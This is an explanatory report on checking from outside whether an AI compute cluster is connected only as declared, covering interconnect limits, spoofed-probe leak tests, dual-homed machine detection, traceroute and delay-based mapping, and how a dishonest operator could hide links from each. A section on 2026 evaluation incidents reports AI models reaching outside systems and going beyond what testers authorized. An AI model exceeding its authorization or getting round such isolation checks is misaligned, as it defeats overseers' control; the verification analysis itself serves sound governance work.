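# Checking from outside whether a compute cluster is connected only as declared

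## What does a cluster's connectivity declaration say, and why would anyone check it?

An AI cluster is a group of servers that hold specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), on a network fast enough for thousands of those chips to work on one job. The party that runs the cluster is the operator, which is called the "prover" in many papers. An outsider may want the operator to list the cluster's endpoints (machines or addresses that can receive and answer network traffic) and the links that leave the cluster, with each link's speed and what is at the other end. That list is a connectivity declaration. The outside party that tests it, such as a regulator, a foreign government or a hired auditor, is the verifier.

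The verifier's easiest tool to use is the probe, a packet or stream of packets sent to observe the response. Probes can confirm a link the operator declared or expose one the operator left out. They are much weaker evidence that no other link exists, which is usually what the verifier most wants to know.

### The networks inside a cluster

A large cluster runs several networks side by side. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies*, a reference design for customers building with its GB300 racks of 72 GPUs, shows the current pattern. The fastest links are NVIDIA's NVLink connections, which join chips directly within a server or rack. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts NVLink's speed at about 600 gigabytes per second even for the older A100 chip.

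Between servers runs the compute fabric, which engineers call "east-west" because it carries traffic sideways among peers. Each GPU has its own network card, rated at 800 gigabits per second. The card splits that into two 400-gigabit ports leading to two separate sets of switches, so a failure on one side halves the speed and does not cut the chip off. One rack therefore has 144 links into the compute fabric alone. (Network engineers count in bits and most other people in bytes, eight bits to the byte: 800 Gb/s is 100 GB/s, and 1 Gb/s is 125 MB/s.)

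A "north-south" network handles shared storage, server setup and internet access. Its link out of the building, to an internet provider or a second site, is called the uplink. Finally, an out-of-band management network connects to the small controllers that switch servers on and off and report faults. NVIDIA keeps this network physically separate from the networks that users can access. Its switch management ports run at 1 Gb/s, much slower than the compute fabric.

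No single device in the building can detect all of the cluster's connections. A server's main processor detects its own network interfaces, while network cards and switches detect only the devices directly attached to them (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). Management software can assemble a map of the whole cluster, but the operator runs that software.

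Data crosses an ordinary network in packets, short blocks of perhaps 1,500 bytes, each with a header containing the sender's and destination's addresses. A switch moves packets among machines on one local network. A router joins different networks. It looks up the packet's destination address in a table and forwards the packet to the next router. Each step is a hop, and the chain of hops is the route. The gateway is the router at a network's edge, through which traffic enters and leaves. A firewall at or near the gateway drops the packets that the operator has configured it to drop.

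Four consequences of this design matter throughout this report. The sender writes a packet's source address, so the address does not prove who sent it. Routers follow tables that their operator configures, so a cable that is live at both ends will never carry a probe if no table sends traffic over it. Many machines have private addresses that work only inside the operator's network, so nobody outside can send them a packet directly. And a machine that receives a probe need not reply.

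### Four claims in one sentence

"The cluster is connected only as declared" sounds like a single statement. It contains four, and a verifier has to test them differently:

1. The endpoint claim: the declared endpoints exist. This is a positive claim.
2. The link claim: the declared links exist and run to the stated far ends. This is also positive.
3. The speed claim: each link is no faster than stated. This is an upper bound.
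4. The completeness claim: no other link carries data in or out. This is a negative.

One good observation can support a positive claim. If a declared endpoint responds, something is running at that address, though the verifier may not know what. The speed claim is harder to confirm. A verifier who pushes 900 Mb/s through a link declared at 1 Gb/s learns that the link carries at least 900 Mb/s, but not what its maximum is. Such a measurement is one-sided evidence, meaning that it bounds a quantity from one direction only. A transfer at 3 Gb/s would refute the declaration, but no slow transfer can prove it. The completeness claim is harder still. One packet that arrives over an undeclared link refutes it, but a thousand probes that find nothing cannot rule out links they did not cross.

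The positive claims are worth testing even though few operators would want to exaggerate their own networks. An operator who has moved chips elsewhere might declare phantom endpoints to keep the count right, and a real link might end somewhere other than the declared far end. Still, the speed and completeness claims matter more for policy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for chip use in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separating checking that declared uses follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses.

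### From the fixed set to the interconnect limit

The strongest reason to want a connectivity declaration comes from proposals to let chips serve AI models but not train large new ones. These proposals rely on the two tasks producing different network traffic. Training a large model usually involves running many copies of it at once, each on different data. After every step, each copy has a list of corrections (gradients), one for every parameter in the model, and the copies must average their lists before any of them can continue. Serving a finished model to users (inference) needs no such exchange, because each copy handles its requests independently.

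Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, turned this into a mechanism called the "fixed set" in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer assembles chips into a pod, a small group with fast links among themselves and slow links to everything else. Each chip will connect at high speed only to the others in its pod, and should stop working if it detects tampering. A looser variant gives every chip a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many others it may connect to, which a regulator can raise or lower. The fixed set is awkward in practice because chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and someone has to be able to replace them.

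Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, moved the restriction from the chip to the network equipment so that it could apply to hardware already in use. Their interconnect limit caps the data rate between pods. As an illustration, they suggest pods of 128 chips and a cap of 1 Mb/s in each direction, with a physical switch that inspectors and cameras can watch. The switch has to open now and then because, at 1 Mb/s, loading the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model into a pod would take about 75 days.

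Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who have since prototyped the idea on a small cluster, work the numbers for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient:

671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.342 terabytes per training step, sent and also received

With a step every ten seconds, that comes to about 134 GB/s in each direction. For inference they take a node of 72 GPUs, a generous 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second from each GPU, and two bytes per token:

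72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 megabytes per second

Training therefore needs about 93,000 times as much traffic as serving. Scher and Thiergart had found a wider gap for Llama, 131 GB/s against 85 KB/s, or about 1.5 million to one. Most of the difference arises because the later estimate assumes about 32 times as many tokens per chip for serving. The suggested cap of 1 Mb/s looked generous in 2024, but a serving node would now need 1.44 MB/s, more than eleven times as much. If text can be compressed to one bit per token, as Scher and Thiergart think likely, the same node would need only 90 KB/s and fit under the cap.

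Now suppose the operator has one link that is missing from the declaration, running at an unremarkable 1 Gb/s.

| Traffic | Rate in one direction |
|---|---|
| Suggested cap between pods (1 Mb/s) | 0.125 MB/s |
| Serving the 671-billion-parameter model from 72 GPUs | 1.4 MB/s |
| Low-communication training of the 405-billion-parameter model, per pod | 13.1 MB/s |
| One undeclared 1 Gb/s link | 125 MB/s |
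| Ordinary training of the 671-billion-parameter model | 134,000 MB/s |

The undeclared link is too slow for ordinary training, but it could support a hidden run that communicates less. A single set of gradients would take about three hours to cross the link, and ordinary training needs to send one every ten seconds. Someone hiding a training run would not train in the ordinary way, though. Each pod can train for a hundred or more steps before synchronizing with the others, and it can compress the data it then sends. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each technique cuts communication a hundredfold and multiply the two savings, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 MB/s per pod. The undeclared link carries more than nine times that. They call the estimate rough, with good reason, because the compression result comes from adjusting an existing model rather than training a new one, and the evidence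 for training so long between synchronizations comes mostly from small models. Even if the true requirement is five times higher, the link is fast enough for one pod.

Alternatively, each pod can hold a slice of the model's layers and pass intermediate results to the next pod. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, for a model shaped to suit this method, the 1 Mb/s cap would limit training to 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's actual training. An undeclared 1 Gb/s link at each boundary would raise the compressed figure a thousandfold to 1.25 million, about half of Llama's rate.

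So even very ordinary links can matter to a verifier. A port on the management network runs at 1 Gb/s, although an operator would have to recable or reprogram something to send training data over it. A 5G phone reaches perhaps half that speed, which is why Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. O'Gara and colleagues warn that just a few compromised devices could secretly pass averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

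Even a true and complete declaration would leave gaps in such a regime. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, is mostly inference with a little weight-updating, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin doubt that interconnect limits would reliably catch it. They have the same doubt about methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects fixed-set schemes to bring only modest near-term benefits, which may fade quickly as distributed training improves. These are objections to the cap as a policy, but wherever a cap exists, undeclared links also matter more as training needs less communication, because a smaller hidden link is then enough for the same training.

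In the protocol that Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe, the operator installs monitoring software and then attests that it covers all links between nodes. In the weakest version of the protocol, this completeness claim rests on the operator's word alone. They describe their own software-only prototype as trivially spoofable, since the operator controls the machines that do the measuring.

### What the law requires today

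As of December 2026, no treaty or law requires an operator to file a connectivity declaration of this kind, though a few existing duties are similar.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing power demand to report their total provisioned bandwidth, incoming and outgoing, and their total traffic for the year. The purpose is to rate sustainability. Operators report totals across all their connections, without listing individual links or where they lead, and may take the figures from any adequately reliable source. The Commission and the member states must keep each site's figures confidential, but some companies publish their own. Verizon (2026) reports 1.82 GB/s in each direction and yearly traffic that averages about 5 or 6 MB/s. These totals don't show whether the capacity comes from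 one cable or fifteen. The form also has "Gbps" in the unit column and "GBps" beside the number, so the intended bandwidth is unclear by a factor of eight.

American rules have used network speed mainly to decide which clusters they cover. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposal from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covered large clusters of machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" (quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*). "Transitively" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, so one extra fast link could merge two clusters into a reportable one. The 2023 executive order behind the proposal set the threshold at 100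 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024). A 1 Gb/s link would not have counted under either threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The closest match to a connectivity declaration is in export control. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, a foreign data centre that wants standing approval to receive controlled chips must supply "an explanation of the network infrastructure and architecture and service providers" and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, checked in June 2026, still has the clause. The clause binds only data centres that apply, and it doesn't require a format that would let anyone test the explanation link by link.

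### Who is declaring, and where the verifier stands

How much a probe proves depends on the operator being tested. Some operators are honest and their declarations are correct. Testing takes up their time and reveals some private information, and the danger is a false alarm, because a misread delay or a stray address can look like a hidden link.

Other declarations are honest but mistaken. With 144 fabric links per rack and several networks in the building, a contractor could easily leave a cable in place, or an engineer could forget a backup uplink. Probing works best in this case because the operator isn't trying to hide anything, so its machines answer probes according to their ordinary settings.

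A dishonest operator that controls its own network sets the routing tables and firewall and owns the endpoints. It can drop or delay a probe, forge the reply, or unplug a link during the test. It cannot change how the internet behaves beyond its gateway.

A dishonest operator with helpers elsewhere has some of that power too. A friendly company or government agency may control the far end of the hidden link, answer probes for an endpoint that is not where it should be, or carry the traffic without reporting it. This possibility deserves to be taken seriously because Scher and Thiergart assume that the adversaries are well-resourced states.

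The verifier does not know which of these operators it faces. A method that catches only honest mistakes is still worth running, since it takes little effort and mistakes are common, but a clean result should not reassure anyone worried about a dishonest operator.

The verifier also has to choose a vantage point, the place from which it sends or receives traffic. The easiest option is to use servers elsewhere on the internet. This requires little cooperation, but the servers can reach only what the cluster's gateway lets through, which normally excludes the compute fabric and the management network.

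A second vantage point is inside a job on the cluster. The verifier runs its own program on the chips, using time it pays for or the operator grants. The program can measure the links between servers and try to connect outside the cluster by routes the operator did not declare. But the operator still owns the underlying machine and decides which parts of the network the job can access.

Last, the verifier can check on the wire by attaching its own equipment to a cable, such as a network tap that copies or fingerprints the traffic. This requires physical access and considerable trust from the operator. The tap records all traffic on that cable, including traffic that no probe would detect, but it can't cover cables the verifier doesn't know about.

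## Can probe packets reveal a link that was not declared?

A verifier can sometimes expose an undeclared link with a leak test, which tries to get a machine in the cluster to send a packet over that link. From inside the cluster, the verifier sends the machine a probe with a false source address (a spoofed packet). The address belongs to a listener, a second computer that the verifier runs outside the cluster, so the machine sends its reply there. If the reply arrives, the cluster has a connection to the outside, and the packet usually contains enough information to work out which machine sent it and through which gateway.

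### One probe, step by step

Suppose the connectivity declaration lists a single uplink, whose gateway has the public address 198.51.100.1. The verifier has a computer inside the cluster and a listener on the internet at 203.0.113.50. Somebody has plugged a cellular modem into the server at 10.0.0.25, and the declaration doesn't mention it. The modem's public address is 192.0.2.77. (All the public addresses here come from ranges reserved for documentation.)

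1. The verifier's inside computer sends 10.0.0.25 an echo request, the packet behind the familiar "ping" command. The source address is 203.0.113.50, and the data field contains a tag: the target's own address, 10.0.0.25.
2. The internal network delivers the probe by its destination address, so the false source address makes no difference yet.
3. The server copies the data field, including the tag, into an echo reply addressed to 203.0.113.50.
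4. The server looks for 203.0.113.50 in its routing table and finds no specific entry. It therefore uses its default route, the entry for every address that has none of its own. On this server the default route leads to the modem.
5. The modem replaces the server's private address with 192.0.2.77 and sends the reply to the internet.
6. The listener records a packet with the tag 10.0.0.25 and the source address 192.0.2.77.

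The tag identifies the leaking machine, and the source address identifies the gateway. Because 192.0.2.77 is not in the declaration, the verifier has found an undeclared link. A reply from 198.51.100.1 would have shown only that the declared gateway lets such packets out.

The tag is necessary because of the address substitution in step 5. Most gateways make this substitution, called network address translation (NAT), because private addresses don't work on the internet. Without a tag, the listener's record would show that something inside had leaked but not what.

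The source address is less reliable than the tag. An operator might forget to list a spare address of the declared gateway, and traffic from that address would then seem to come through a hidden link. A real hidden link might run to the operator's other office and reach the internet through a declared gateway there, so its traffic would show a declared address. Some replies leave without address translation, so the listener has no gateway address to compare.

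Many machines ignore pings, so the verifier can also send the packet that opens an ordinary web connection. That packet includes a 32-bit sequence number, which the sender can choose, and the receiver acknowledges it by returning the number plus one. An internet address of the older kind (IPv4) is also 32 bits long, so it fits exactly:

10.0.0.25 = 10 × 2²⁴ + 25 = 167,772,185

The server acknowledges 167,772,186, and the listener subtracts one to recover the address. A server that refuses the connection normally acknowledges the same number, so the listener can identify that server too.

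Neither tag is secret, so anyone who knew the scheme could send the listener a forged answer and make an honest operator look guilty. That would be a real worry if the verifier were acting for a rival government. A long random code in each probe would prevent such forgeries. A ping has room for one, but the sequence number is already full.

### Twenty years of leak tests

In December 2005, Coen Bongers needed to find machines on a customer's network that had their own internet connections. He described this test to a mailing list and asked for advice. The security researcher HD Moore had already built tools for it. In his reply, *Re: Finding multi-homed, internet connected, systems* (Moore, 2005), he pointed Bongers to the tools and a paper, and he then announced both on a second list in *Rogue Network Link Detection* (Moore, 2005). The concern at the time was employees who bypassed company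 internet controls using cable modems, wireless networks or even leased lines.

Route Fifty's *Program detects dangers that run silent, run deep* (2005) describes a commercial version that was already on sale, Lumeta's IPsonar. Customers could use Lumeta's listeners in New Jersey, and security-conscious government agencies could set up their own. IPsonar also looked for two-step leaks, in which a device can't reach the listener but can send traffic to another device that can.

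Jonas Hansen's free tool of the same year shows how much depends on the type of packet. Hansen (2005), in *netleak*, compares the test to filling a bucket with water to find the hole. The manual for netleak describes three kinds of probe:

- The default is a normal echo request, as in the example above.
- A UDP packet (a simple message that needs no connection) goes to port 0, where no program should be waiting. The target should return an error message that quotes the packet. Linux quoted enough to include the tag, but Windows 2000 stopped after the headers, so the tag was lost.
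- A packet with a deliberately malformed header should pass through routers and provoke an error from the target. Hansen expected this one to work best but called it experimental.

Hansen tried the malformed packet on two home routers that performed NAT. One let it through. The other dropped it and let through only the echo request, so Hansen recommends sending all three packets.

Moore, credited as hdm, later rewrote the test as *Rogue Gateway Detection* for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing security by attempting break-ins. The sending half sends each target a ping and a connection request, with the target's address in the ping's data and in the connection request's sequence number. The receiving half runs on the listener and prints the internal address and the gateway for each answer. Rapid7, which maintains Metasploit, says the test is meant to find the external address behind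 each machine's default route.

By 2015 the Dutch firm idefense had built Palea, a tool for the same job. NLnet's *Palea* gives the example of a trusted device with a cellular dongle in its USB port. Palea can run around the clock to catch temporary connections, which helps a verifier because an operator can unplug a modem before a scheduled test.

Moore (2023), in *Wires & øutli∂rs*, says the method is still effective after 18 years, but describes the wider field of finding such links as "a graveyard of commercialization attempts".

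### What it means when no answer arrives

An answer at the listener is strong evidence of a path. Silence has many possible causes, and only one of them is good news.

| Why the listener received nothing | What the verifier can try |
|---|---|
| The target ignores that type of packet | Send other types |
| A NAT device inside the cluster replaced the false source address on the way to the target | Send from a computer closer to the target |
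| The verifier never probed that address | Search more addresses |
| The link was unplugged or switched off | Repeat the test, or run it continuously |
| The target's route to the listener doesn't use the hidden link | Put a listener on the network at the far end |
| A firewall or gateway dropped the answer | Little, if the operator controls it |
| The cluster has no undeclared link | Nothing to find |

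Routing is probably the most serious of these problems for AI clusters. A hidden link that carries training data between two buildings would normally carry traffic only for the addresses at the other end, so a server's answer to an internet listener would follow the default route to the declared gateway, not the hidden link. In principle the verifier can get around this, because netleak and similar tools work between any two networks. Suppose the operator declares that clusters A and B are not connected, and the verifier has a computer in each. If the computer in A sends a server in A a probe with the address of the computer in B as its false source, the server should send its answer towards B. If B's private addresses can't be reached over the internet, an answer that arrives there must have used another path.

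Routes can differ by direction, so ten clusters would need 10 × 9 = 90 such tests. The verifier still has to guess where the hidden link goes, so all 90 tests would miss a link to a building it doesn't know about.

A tester can easily search every private IPv4 address. The three private ranges contain about 17.9 million addresses, so a full sweep at 10,000 probes per second takes half an hour. Hansen notes that netleak misses address blocks the tester didn't think of, but this sweep covers all the private ones. It can't cover IPv6, the newer system, because one ordinary IPv6 subnet has 2⁶⁴ addresses and would take 58 million years to sweep at the same speed. Moore's workaround is to ping a special address that reaches every IPv6 machine on the local network, which finds the machines that answer.

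The verifier must also be able to send spoofed packets from inside the cluster. A rented job runs inside the cluster, but cloud providers commonly drop packets whose source address doesn't belong to the machine that sent them, and some corporate routers do too. FireMon, which sells the successor to Lumeta's product, states in *Leak Path Discovery* that its leak test is not intended for use in the cloud. So the operator would have to let the verifier attach a computer to the internal network or exempt the verifier's job from the filter.

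Even then, an ordinary firewall can keep a leak from showing up. NAT gateways often drop a reply if they have no record of a matching request, and in a leak test the request never passed through them. This alone might hide an honest operator's backup modem. To hide a link deliberately, an operator needs only one rule that blocks everything on it except the traffic it was built for.

### Finding machines that sit on two networks

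Some methods look for a machine connected to two networks, because any such machine could pass data between them. These methods don't need a packet to leave the building. In *Mind the Gap*, Moore (2026) lists common ways that a machine is connected to two networks by accident. An engineer adds a second connection to a server for a migration and leaves the cable in place. A supplier's appliance opens a permanent support tunnel to the supplier. Console servers, which give engineers emergency access to switches and firewalls, often have a cellular backup link. A data centre could easily contain all of these, and an operator who wrote the connectivity declaration from network diagrams would miss them.

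The easiest approach is to query the machine for its addresses. Windows machines often still respond to queries over NetBIOS, an old naming service. The verifier requests a machine's name, then requests the addresses that belong to that name. In Moore's 2023 example, the reply for "Server01" contains both 10.0.0.4 and 192.168.0.5, so the machine has a connection to a second network. Another Windows service lists a machine's addresses to anyone who connects, without a password. If the verifier has read access to SNMP, a monitoring protocol, it can also retrieve the addresses, routing tables and recent neighbours of many network devices.

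Probing the controllers on the management network can reveal just as much. Moore probed 125,430 out-of-band management devices that were reachable from the internet, and used their responses to locate 971 of the servers they manage. That is under 1%, and all 971 came from one manufacturer's controllers. But Moore needed no password, and 531 of the servers had internal addresses that an outsider shouldn't be able to learn. In 72% of cases the server was in a different block of 256 addresses from its controller, so searching only the controller's block would have missed it.

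A reply from an unexpected address can also reveal an undeclared link. Suppose the verifier sends a tagged probe to 10.0.0.25, this time with its true source address, and receives the tag back from 10.99.0.7. Either one machine holds both addresses or something between them is redirecting traffic, and a declaration should account for both possibilities.

A verifier can use packets with low hop limits to find machines that forward other machines' traffic. A packet's hop limit is a counter that each router reduces by one. When it reaches zero, the router discards the packet and normally sends an error to the source (traceroute relies on the same errors). To test a server, the verifier sends it a packet addressed to another network, with a hop limit of 1. A machine set to forward traffic returns the error, while an ordinary machine discards the packet silently.

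Moore found forwarding switched on in many printers and in Linux machines that run containers, which are isolated packages of software. Installing common container software switches it on without leaving a log entry. AI clusters commonly run their jobs in containers, so the test could flag a large share of servers that have no undeclared link. An error shows that forwarding is on, but the machine may have no second network to forward to. The installation in Moore's example also sets the firewall to drop forwarded packets by default.

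### Matching one machine across two networks

If a machine doesn't list its addresses, the verifier can scan two networks separately and look for a machine that appears in both. SSH, the usual protocol for remote administration, gives each server a cryptographic host key, which the server presents before anyone logs in. If 10.10.0.41 and 10.99.0.7 present the same host key, they may belong to one machine connected to both networks. The verifier can also compare the certificates that secure web connections, or the identifier that many devices send in the current version of SNMP.

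They may also be two machines that an engineer copied from one template. Moore suggests that one key on 40 machines points to a template and one key on two addresses points to a single machine, but warns that the key alone can't show which explanation is right. Copied keys are common in the equipment that a verifier would care about. Of the management devices in Moore's survey, 13,499 used a certificate key that the manufacturer had put in every unit. Operators also tend to install the servers in a cluster from one image, so a verifier should expect many false matches unless each server generates its own key.

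A serial number is better evidence, because reinstallation doesn't change it. If two addresses report the same restart count as well as the same SNMP identifier, coincidence is less likely. A mismatch is weak evidence that the addresses belong to different devices, since a device can replace its keys and some identifiers change at every restart.

Clock drift can link two addresses even when the keys differ. No two quartz clocks run at exactly the same speed, and many machines put timestamps in their packets. The verifier collects timestamps from an address for some hours, subtracts its own clock's reading from each, and fits a straight line to the difference:

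difference at time t = a + s × t

Here a is the initial difference and s is the drift. A clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains 0.00002 × 86,400 = 1.7 seconds per day. Two addresses with the same drift could belong to one machine. On its own, a match is weak evidence in a data centre, because thousands of clocks have drifts within a narrow range. The operator also usually keeps the clocks synchronized, which can remove most of the drift the verifier wants to measure.

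All of these methods find machines that could join two networks. They don't show that any data crosses, and they miss any machine whose second network the verifier can't scan.

### What people have found with them

The first report from someone running Moore's code came within hours. In *Re: Rogue Network Link Detection*, DanB-FD (2005) found that about 15 addresses at a third party's data centre would relay spoofed traffic, and that every internet phone in the company could also be used to bypass the firewall. DanB-FD then used the code to check whether the firewall contractor's changes had taken effect at each site, which is close to how a verifier would check a declaration.

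Later cases are similar. runZero's *Inside-Out Attack Surface Management* describes a large financial company whose senior staff had laptops with built-in cellular modems. The laptops stayed on the cellular network while also connected to the office network, and some mobile providers gave them public addresses that the laptops' firewalls did not protect. Moore's 2026 talk describes a printer connected to both a corporate network and a network for payment card data, with forwarding switched on between them.

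These reports show that undeclared links are easy to create and that simple probes find some of them. They don't show what fraction the probes find, because none describes a trial in which someone planted a known number of hidden links in a realistic network and counted how many the test caught. The sources also have reasons to report successes. Moore co-founded runZero, which sells network discovery software, and a user who runs a leak test and finds nothing is unlikely to write about it.

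### AI test environments that had internet access in 2026

Several AI companies learned in 2026 that environments they believed to be isolated were not. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had reached real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access, because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the test environments, knew the connection was open until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. OpenAI (2026) reported the same problem with Irregular's tests a few days later, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta was also affected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the access was unintentional.

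This is a clear case of an honest but mistaken operator. If anyone had asked for a connectivity declaration, the answer would have been "no internet access", and the people who signed it would have believed it. The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, about six months before the review. A leak test was not needed to find the path. It was open and nobody was hiding it, so trying to connect to an outside server from each test machine would probably have exposed it. Anthropic concluded that checking all internet paths beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

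Anthropic's review first searched about 141,000 test runs in which it thought a model could have had internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that this search had missed another set of runs with internet access, and that one of those runs contained a fourth incident. There is also no public total for all of Irregular's customers, as The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* points out.

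Not every incident that summer was caused by an unintended connection. OpenAI's statement also covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately turned on internet access. Models went beyond what the institute had authorized, but the network was connected as planned, so checking the connections would have found nothing wrong.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and cuts the entire cluster off at the network's edge. Teams of its strongest models continually test this isolation by trying to reach the internet or contact agents that should be out of reach. This is a tougher test than a fixed list of probes because the models can adapt when an attempt fails.

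An earlier round of this testing found a problem that a leak test would have missed. After an incident in July, OpenAI closed many of its outside connections but kept a few for logging, measurement and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of those services. OpenAI knew about these connections and could have declared them all, so a verifier who traced a probe's answer to one of them would have recorded a declared link without finding the vulnerability.

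## How far can traceroute and delay-based topology maps be trusted?

A leak test shows that a packet got out of the cluster and usually which gateway it used, but not the route it took. To compare a whole connectivity declaration with the real network, the verifier needs a map. The usual tool is traceroute, which lists the routers between two machines. Network tomography instead infers the shape of a network from delays alone. Both methods are useful when the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator can distort either kind of map. Neither kind includes links that the probes never cross.

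### How traceroute works

Traceroute relies on packets' hop limits and on the errors that routers return when a limit runs out.

1. The verifier sends the target a packet with a hop limit of 1. It expires at the first router, which returns a "time exceeded" error. The error carries the router's address, which becomes the first line of the output.
2. The verifier sends a second packet with a hop limit of 2. It passes the first router and expires at the second, which returns its own error.
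3. The verifier keeps raising the limit until a packet reaches the target. That packet is for a port where no program is waiting, so the target returns a different error, "port unreachable", and the trace is complete.

Suppose the verifier traces the route to a declared endpoint at 198.51.100.20, behind the declared gateway:

| Hop | Address | Round-trip time | Who runs the device |
|---|---|---|---|
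| 1 | 203.0.113.1 | 0.4 ms | The verifier |
| 2 | 192.0.2.9 | 3.1 ms | An internet provider |
| 3 | 198.51.100.1 | 8.0 ms | The operator (gateway) |
| 4 | 198.51.100.20 | 8.2 ms | The operator (endpoint) |

The operator's equipment wrote the last two lines. A router fills in the source address of its error messages, and the verifier has no way to check it. An operator can therefore suppress a line, change its address, or add lines for routers that don't exist. Thimmaraju, Schiff and Schmid (2017), in *Software-Defined Adversarial Trajectory Sampling*, rule out traceroute for hostile networks because a compromised router doesn't have to reply truthfully. Traceroute packets are also easy to recognise, and Avramopoulos and Rexford, in *Stealth Probing*, point out that an adversary can treat them better than ordinary traffic to avoid detection. They add that many internet providers switch off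 the error messages, so a missing line is not suspicious in itself.

Some equipment never appears in a trace. A switch forwards packets within one local network without changing the hop limit, so a trace between two racks may omit every switch between them. A tunnel wraps each packet inside another, and the routers along the way normally reduce only the outer packet's hop limit, so a route through three cities can look like one hop.

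The traceroute lines before the gateway are better evidence, because they come from other companies' routers. If the declaration lists a single uplink, to provider A, and traces from some vantage points arrive through provider B, the cluster probably has a second uplink. This check could easily catch a backup uplink that an honest operator forgot to declare. It won't catch a private link between two buildings, because the operator doesn't announce that link to the rest of the internet, so no outside router will send packets over it. Traceroute also shows only the outward route, and replies may come back another way.

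### Mapping a network from delays

Network tomography uses the fact that two packets on the same link can delay each other. The verifier sends packets to many pairs of destinations and measures how much they interfere. From this it can estimate how much of the route each pair shares, and so the shape of the network, without needing routers to identify themselves.

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RoTO*, use a standard model for a network shaped like a tree, with one source at the root and the destinations as its leaves:

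X = Aμ

- μ is the list of link delays, with one entry for each of the m links inside the tree.
- A is a grid of zeros and ones that describes the tree. It has a row for every pair of destinations and a column for every link. An entry is 1 if the link is on the route to both destinations. With l destinations there are l(l − 1)/2 rows.
- X is the list of measurements. Du and colleagues call it end-to-end delay, but because each row of A is a pair, each entry of X is the delay on the part of the route that the pair shares.

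The verifier measures X and wants to recover A.

A "sandwich" of three packets measures one entry of X. The verifier sends a small packet, a, to destination 1, then a large packet, b, to destination 2, and immediately afterward another small packet, c, to destination 1. If b is 1,500 bytes, it takes 12 microseconds to get onto a 1 Gb/s link, and c has to wait behind it. This happens on every link that b and c share, and c doesn't make up the delay after their routes split. The gap between a and c therefore grows by about 12 microseconds per shared link.

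With two destinations there is only one pair, so the verifier learns only the length of the shared stretch. Three destinations are enough to show how the paths branch. Suppose link 1 runs from the source to router U, which connects directly to destination 3. Link 2 runs from U to router V, which connects to destinations 1 and 2. Both links run at 1 Gb/s, so μ = (12, 12).

| Pair of destinations | Link 1 | Link 2 | Shared delay X |
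|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 24 µs |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 µs |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 µs |

The two middle columns are A. To recover the tree, the verifier works backwards, starting with the largest value. Destinations 1 and 2 share the most, so their routes part last, and the verifier joins them at a router. Each shares only 12 microseconds with destination 3, so the route to destination 3 must branch off earlier. Rooted neighbour-joining, a standard algorithm, repeats this step on larger networks until only the source is left.

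If the declaration had put all three destinations behind V, every pair should have shown 24 microseconds, so the two values of 12 would contradict it. The verifier didn't need any router to identify itself, which is a strength of the method.

Du and colleagues prove that, if the link delays are known, different trees always give different values of X, so perfect measurements would identify the tree. A verifier seldom knows the link delays or has perfect measurements. Two 2 Gb/s links in a row would add the same 12 microseconds as one 1 Gb/s link, so the map shows where routes branch but not every device along them. Other traffic adds random delays, which the verifier has to average out over many repeated measurements.

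AI clusters are even harder to map this way. On a 400 Gb/s port of the compute fabric, the large packet takes only 30 nanoseconds to send, so the signal is 400 times smaller. The fabric also isn't a tree, since packets to the same destination may take different routes through its two sets of switches. Tomography works better on the slower network that connects the cluster to the outside.

More fundamentally, X contains only links that the probes cross. If a server at V has a hidden cable to another building and uses it only for training data, every entry in the table stays the same without the operator having to disguise anything.

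### Hiding the map from the prober

Researchers have also studied how to defeat tomography, treating the prober as an attacker who could use the map to, for example, flood the most important link. In verification, the prober is the verifier and the defender is the operator. An honest operator might run such a defence for ordinary security reasons, so a distorted map doesn't prove bad faith.

The defences work by changing the delays the prober measures. In *SecureNT*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2024) simulated one defence on four real network layouts. Without it, the prober's map became almost identical to the true one as the number of probes rose, with a similarity score approaching 1.0. With it, the score averaged 0.79 and hardly changed between 200 and 1,800 probes, because averaging removes random noise but not a distortion that is the same every time.

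SecureNT also lets trusted users detect congested links almost as well as before. This helps a verifier little, because the congestion test requires a correct map of the network, which the verifier is still trying to obtain.

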